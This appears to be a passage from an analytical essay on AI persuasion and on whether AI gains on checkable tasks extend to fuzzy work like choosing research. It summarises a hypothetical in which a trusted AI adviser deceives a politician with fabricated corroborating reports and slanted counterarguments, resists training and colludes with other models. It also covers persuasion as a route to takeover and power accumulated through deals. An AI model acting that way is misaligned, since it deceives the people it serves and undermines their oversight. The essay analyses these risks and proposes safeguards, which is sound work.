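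Simon expects such bottlenecks to hold for the foreseeable future, "for good and ill". Barriers that stop a political party's chatbot from reaching voters will also block efforts he considers good, such as using AI to talk people out of harmful conspiracy theories or into quitting smoking.

The counterargument is that getting attention is a skill, and AI may acquire it. A system that could build a popular channel, write posts that people share or keep up a friendship for months would no longer need an audience of paid study participants. In October, Linch placed current AI "somewhere between the median human level and median professional human level" at persuasion in this broad sense, with moderate uncertainty. The laboratory results alone would suggest a higher rank, but Linch gave them less weight than an overall impression of how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world.

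That impression confuses what AI can do with how people use it. If campaigns have mostly used chatbots to collect complaints about potholes, the lack of results is weak evidence about how well chatbots can persuade. Linch's ranking is more convincing for the parts of persuasion that many people have already tried to automate, such as building an audience for fake accounts, because those attempts mostly failed.

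Even very capable systems would compete for a limited supply of attention, because people have only so many hours in a day. If every campaign gets an AI that is excellent at attracting attention, most of the gains will cancel out, and the average message may get no more readers than before. One actor with a much better system than the rest could still do well, so limited attention restricts total persuasion much more firmly than it restricts a single leader.

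### An AI that officials already trust

None of these barriers would protect someone who consults an AI all day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about AI in government, describes a busy politician whose AI tries to convince them that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The AI has been right many times, including about a bill where ignoring its warning cost the state $40 million. Over a month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think tank publishes a report criticising the adviser's record, and angry emails arrive from constituents. AI has written or shaped much of this. When the politician asks for arguments against the claim, the AI gives the weakest ones it can find.

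The author argues that people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. A politician would have good reasons to believe an AI that advised them, because it would usually be right and colleagues who trusted it would work faster. If it then lied, the lie would look like other surprising advice that had turned out to be true. The author limits the claim to slightly outlandish beliefs, and doubts that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, or that it would need to.

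The danger of false corroboration can be put in numbers. Suppose the politician is 1% sure that the adviser is disloyal, and regards each new report as twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. After $k$ independent reports,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 2^k.$$

Six independent reports would raise the odds from 1:99 to 64:99, a probability of about 39%. If all six came from the same AI, they should count as one report, and the probability should be about 2%. A politician who doesn't know where the reports came from will greatly overestimate the probability, even if they reason correctly from what they know.

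The measured barriers matter less in this setting. Reach is no longer a problem because an official who works on tariffs asks about them constantly, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening as the basic-income chatbot did. The assistant can write at length because the official has asked for a briefing, and it matters less if the effects fade because the official will ask again the next day. The closest evidence is the warm-up test in the eight-week experiment, in which slanted answers about social media moved opinions nearly half as much as the open argument about basic income did.

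But the effect on any one person was still small, and an official deciding whether to fire an adviser has much more reason to check than a survey participant does. Officials have also always depended on advisers with their own biases and ambitions. Lobbyists, civil servants and rival colleagues have plenty of influence over ministers, but they can't make a minister believe whatever they like. An AI would be more dangerous than a biased human adviser mainly if it also shaped what the other advisers say, or if decisions became so complicated that nobody could follow them without it.

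The post's evidence that this is coming is mostly about adoption. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Legislators' staff use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. These examples show that officials will have AI advice, but not how far they defer to it. The author also assumes a worst case, in which the AI tries hard to deceive people, resists training and may collude with other models. If competing AIs with different aims advised the same official, one might expose another's lie, though the author isn't sure that it would try to, or that it would be in a position to notice the lie.

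Some proposed safeguards respond directly to the problem of false corroboration. A government could avoid giving its AIs one large shared memory, so that different offices' assistants can't easily coordinate, and it could have rival systems check each other's work. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicise the lies they find. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla similarly suggest independent audits, since covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Audits should work well against a slant that reaches millions of users, but badly against a lie that an assistant tells one official about a colleague, because an auditor would be unlikely to ask about it.

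### Persuasion without lies

An AI might not need to deceive people to persuade them. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that is superhumanly good at finding such actions would be superhumanly persuasive by this method alone. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and manipulation as something that could add to it but isn't required.

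The comparison is with a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps the difference between the two prices. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange deals between them and take a share of the gains, usually as influence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job had almost no formal power and his two predecessors had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as potential trades. He persuaded senators to swap places so that more of them got what they wanted, and they knew he had arranged it. He became immensely powerful, although many of them disliked and distrusted him.

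An AI would add scale. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs of trading partners, and among 10,000 there are about 50 million, more than any human fixer could keep track of. As the AI solved more problems, more people would tell it what they wanted, which would help it find the next deal. It would also avoid the attention problem that makes campaign texts fail, because people would come to it.

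Each deal could be good for the person who accepts it while the sum of them is bad for everyone. Suppose each of $N$ people gains $b$ from a deal, and each deal makes the AI a little more powerful, at a cost of $h$ to every person. Anyone acting alone should accept if $b > h$. If everyone accepts, each person ends up with

$$b - Nh.$$

Suppose each of 1,000 people gains $100 by accepting, and each acceptance costs everyone $1. Each person is $99 better off by accepting, whatever the others do, but if everyone accepts, each person ends up $900 worse off. Refusing costs the refuser $99 and barely slows the AI down. Checking the AI's claims for accuracy wouldn't help, because they are true.

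Johnson could promise a senator a committee seat, and senators knew he would be there next year to reward or punish them. An AI has no such position unless people give it one. In the debt collection study, borrowers were more likely to break promises to a machine than to a person. If that holds generally, an AI would also have trouble with deals that depend on someone keeping their word, though it could still offer help that people can use at once. Binder also considers whether competition between AIs would keep each one's share of the gains small, or whether everyone might have their own AI to assess offers. That could work while the systems are evenly matched, but Binder worries that a small lead would compound, since better deals bring more money and influence, which can be used to find better deals.

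The argument is an untested conjecture about future systems, based on one historical case and an analogy. It does identify a kind of influence that neither the debate experiments nor election results would detect. AI would change people's behavior by changing their incentives, and their opinions could stay the same.

### Linch's case for worrying anyway

Linch agrees with Tadepalli about the present but is much more worried about the future. In the December article, Linch argues that AI manipulation is within the human range today but can far exceed the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch thinks superhuman manipulation would be a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable ways for AI to take over. It could also do catastrophic harm without a takeover, by leaving people with false beliefs just when they need to make good decisions about AI, or by locking in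 preferences they would have dropped after more thought. Linch concludes that people in AI safety should treat persuasion as one of the most important capabilities.

Superhuman here means substantially better than the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton. It doesn't require hypnosis or a sequence of words that hijacks the brain. This definition makes the prediction easier to believe, since the AI would only have to be better at things people already do. It also makes the laboratory results less relevant, because Clinton's abilities went well beyond making many factual claims quickly, such as 37 in 15 minutes.

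The midterms and the failed influence operations are weak evidence against this case because they concern only mass politics. The experiments also support it less strongly than they might seem to. They show that AI has a large advantage over people in a single conversation, but this advantage depends heavily on the volume of text, and there is no comparable evidence that AI is better than people at keeping someone's loyalty for a year.

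After new reports about how fast AI is speeding up AI research, Linch added a note to the December article saying that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. Linch also now leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority. If automated research comes first, today's limits on persuasion offer less reassurance, because automated researchers could work on whatever skills are missing.

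An experiment could test the step that matters most, whether a record of good advice makes people easier to mislead. Researchers could hire about 1,700 professional writers of policy briefs, give them an AI assistant for two months of work on invented cases, and randomly split them into three groups. The assistant would slant its summary of one case in the first week for one group, in the eighth week for another, and never for the third. The researchers would tell everyone about the slant at the end. If accumulated trust is as dangerous as the forum post suggests, the late slant should shift recommendations much more than the early one. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the social media test takes about 570 people per group. Comparing the early and late slants precisely would take more, unless the difference were large. Some participants could also have a second AI from a different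 company review each summary, to test whether rival systems catch each other's omissions when asked.

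## What the gap says about other tasks that are hard to check

Tadepalli thinks the persuasion gap can help predict whether AI's progress on checkable tasks will extend to fuzzy ones, such as deciding what to research. AI does seem to have improved fastest at checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures of AI ability, all of them weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have shared it. Epoch AI found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve without outside tools. A computer can score those problems too, so it isn't enough for a task to be checkable. Developers also have to train models on that kind of task, and Epoch AI thinks they mostly hadn't. (It also had only about a year of data from older models, so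 it could have missed a speed-up.)

### How training favours checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that beat the average. In a simple version, the push from attempt $i$ is proportional to

$$R_i - \bar{R},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and $\bar{R}$ is the average score on that problem. If a model writes a program eight times and two versions pass the tests, the average is 0.25. Each passing version gets a push of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. A computer can often do the marking in seconds, so developers can repeat this over a huge number of problems.

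Marking persuasion is slow and noisy by comparison. Suppose a developer wants to know whether one version of a chatbot moves people a point further than another, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of 20 points. By the same reasoning as for the field experiments, each version needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ conversations, which is 6,400 for a difference $\delta$ of one point. The comparison would cost about $31,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimated for a paid survey panel. Choices of research direction are even harder to mark, because a direction may take a year to pay off and nobody can rerun the year with a different choice.

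Winning attention, however, is fairly easy to check. A campaign knows within a day or so who answered its text, without a survey. If checkability mattered most, AI should be better at getting replies than at changing minds, but Tadepalli's evidence points the other way. The persuasion gap is therefore a poor example of AI succeeding at checkable tasks and failing at fuzzy ones. The low reply rates are more likely due to humans still writing nearly all the opening texts.

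### A missing skill or a missing audience

The gap is evidence about AI's fuzzy skills only if it would be less likely to appear when AI had those skills. In elections it would probably appear either way. Even a chatbot that won over every voter who stayed to talk would gain at most 3,400 votes per million texts in the worked example, too few to notice. Suppose the chance of a quiet election is 95% if AI is bad at fuzzy tasks and 85% if it is good at them. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability that AI is bad at them at

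$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.85} \approx 53\%.$$

A lack of audience also wouldn't hold back a research agent, because a researcher gives it a task and reads what comes back.

Tadepalli could reply that getting attention is part of the skill, as Linch's broader definition of persuasion implies. Research has something similar, since scientists have to interest other scientists in their results. *TastyBench*, a proposed benchmark of research taste, ranks papers by "citation velocity", the rate at which they collect citations:

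$$V(t) = \frac{dC}{dt},$$

where $C$ is the cumulative number of citations. By this measure, an excellent paper that nobody reads is a failure. But an agent inside an AI company that finds a faster way to train models doesn't need citations, because the company can try the method and see.

Cases where people were already paying attention are better evidence of how well AI persuades. GPT-4o ranked near the top of r/ChangeMyView and Javo sold about as well as human staff, but AI callers were worse than humans at collecting debts. AI's skill at persuading attentive people varies with the job, and these cases don't suggest that it generally fails outside the laboratory.

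The better argument for Tadepalli's inference is about how researchers build evaluations. In the contest with experts, software found listeners for the AI, and finding listeners is the hardest part of a campaign's job. In tests of AI research, the hardest part might also be done for the model.

### Judging research proposals

Deciding which research is worth doing is a very fuzzy task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals and counting how often they picked the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human researcher.

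With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing, though clearly below the human estimate. It scored 48% on low reasoning effort and 60% on the maximum, so more reasoning may help.

The answer key is also uncertain, as one would expect with a fuzzy task. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and then kept only the judgements they felt strongly confident about, which raised agreement between raters from 53% to 68%. If each rater independently matches some underlying consensus with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability

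$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 68% implies a $q$ of 80%, close to the 77% estimate, but agreement of 53% implies a $q$ of only 62%. So an experienced researcher might not have scored much higher on the original judgements than Fable 5 did on the cleaned-up ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The commenter thought neither the researchers nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The comparison may also have been unfair because only the humans could talk to each other.

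*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out the more basic problem that the benchmark scores models against experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used later publications as the standard instead. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the researchers scored them by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but much worse on concrete approaches. This method doesn't rely on a few raters' quick impressions, but it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026.

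The direct evidence suggests that AI is not good at choosing research, but both benchmarks partly measure whether a model thinks like human researchers. That is a reasonable proxy for good research judgment while models are worse than experts, but it would become a poor one if they surpassed them.

### Designing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn got a much more favourable result for AI on a related task. They define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their benchmark measures only the last two. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours of computing time per task.

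For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions on the benchmark's eight tasks, which included selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier,

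$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach } s},$$

where $s$ is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 16, the multiplier is 2.5.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so recent progress has mostly been in reaching a good result sooner.

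This is a kind of research judgement, but Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring a submission usually takes under ten minutes, and the model can see its score on a validation set, which is a good guide to its final score. To test how much seeing the score helps, they rewrote four tasks so that the model knew there was a score but couldn't see it or learn how it worked.

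| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the scores cut both multipliers by half or slightly more. But the newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with visible scores and about 9.5 times as efficient with hidden ones. I think this is the most direct evidence on Tadepalli's question, and it suggests that progress on the checkable version carried over to the less checkable one.

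The evidence is thin, though. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores. The tasks also still had a score when it was hidden, whereas an open research problem may not have one.

The transcripts show that both models, with no scores to look at, built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Working out how to measure success is a large part of most fuzzy tasks, so this improvement may matter more than the multipliers.

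Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI's submissions to look for new ideas, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The experts did have better statistical habits. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

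Forecasts depend heavily on the part of taste that the benchmark leaves out. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the pace of AI development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and note that such results are upper bounds if AI improves more slowly at picking problems than at designing experiments.

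### Research and software work in practice

OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use agents, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

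OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If agents' success rates stayed at 60% on routine tasks and 10% on open-ended ones, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% if the routine share grew from 26% to 72%, without the agents improving. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and researchers may equally have started assigning harder work, in which case the figures understate the progress.

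Agents' success also doesn't closely match how easy a task is to check. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those to write code for running finished models, even though code is usually easier to check. Perhaps the code has to meet a higher standard, or monitoring a training run is easier.

OpenAI wrote in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained rare among the agents' tasks. It is hard to tell whether the agents can't do this work or people haven't asked them to, just as it is hard to tell why some campaigns don't use chatbots to persuade.

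Software offers a closer parallel to the persuasion gap, because researchers have compared benchmark results with usefulness at work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation METR, wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear despite rapid progress. They proposed measuring a model by how long humans take to do the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. A few months later, METR published a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

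That gap between tests and real work appeared in coding, the field where work is easiest to check. It exists partly because tests check only some of what makes code good. A program can pass its tests and still be hard for the project's maintainers to use. On Tessl's blog, Bing Liu of Scale AI, who helped create the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, lists the limits of narrow unit-test scoring among the long-standing concerns about such benchmarks.

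The trial used early-2025 tools, so its result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The median OpenAI researcher now says they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents. That doesn't prove the agents help, since the developers in the trial also thought AI was helping them. But researchers who use agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices are probably getting some benefit from them. If so, the early gap in software was a poor guide to what AI could do a year and a half later, and the persuasion gap could also be a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

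### Testing the part that evaluations leave out

The persuasion case adds little to these numbers, but it does suggest checking which part of the job the experimenters did for the AI when a result is impressive. In the contest with experts, the experimenters supplied the listener. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problem and a way to score the answer, and OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over to the AI.

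An experiment could test problem selection directly. Models and experienced researchers would each propose small projects in the same field, and identical agents with the same computing budget would carry out a random selection from each source. A year later, other researchers who didn't know where the ideas came from would judge the results by what people had been able to do with them. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 projects from each source. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, so all 128 would cost about $36,000, and most of the remaining expense would be the judges' time.
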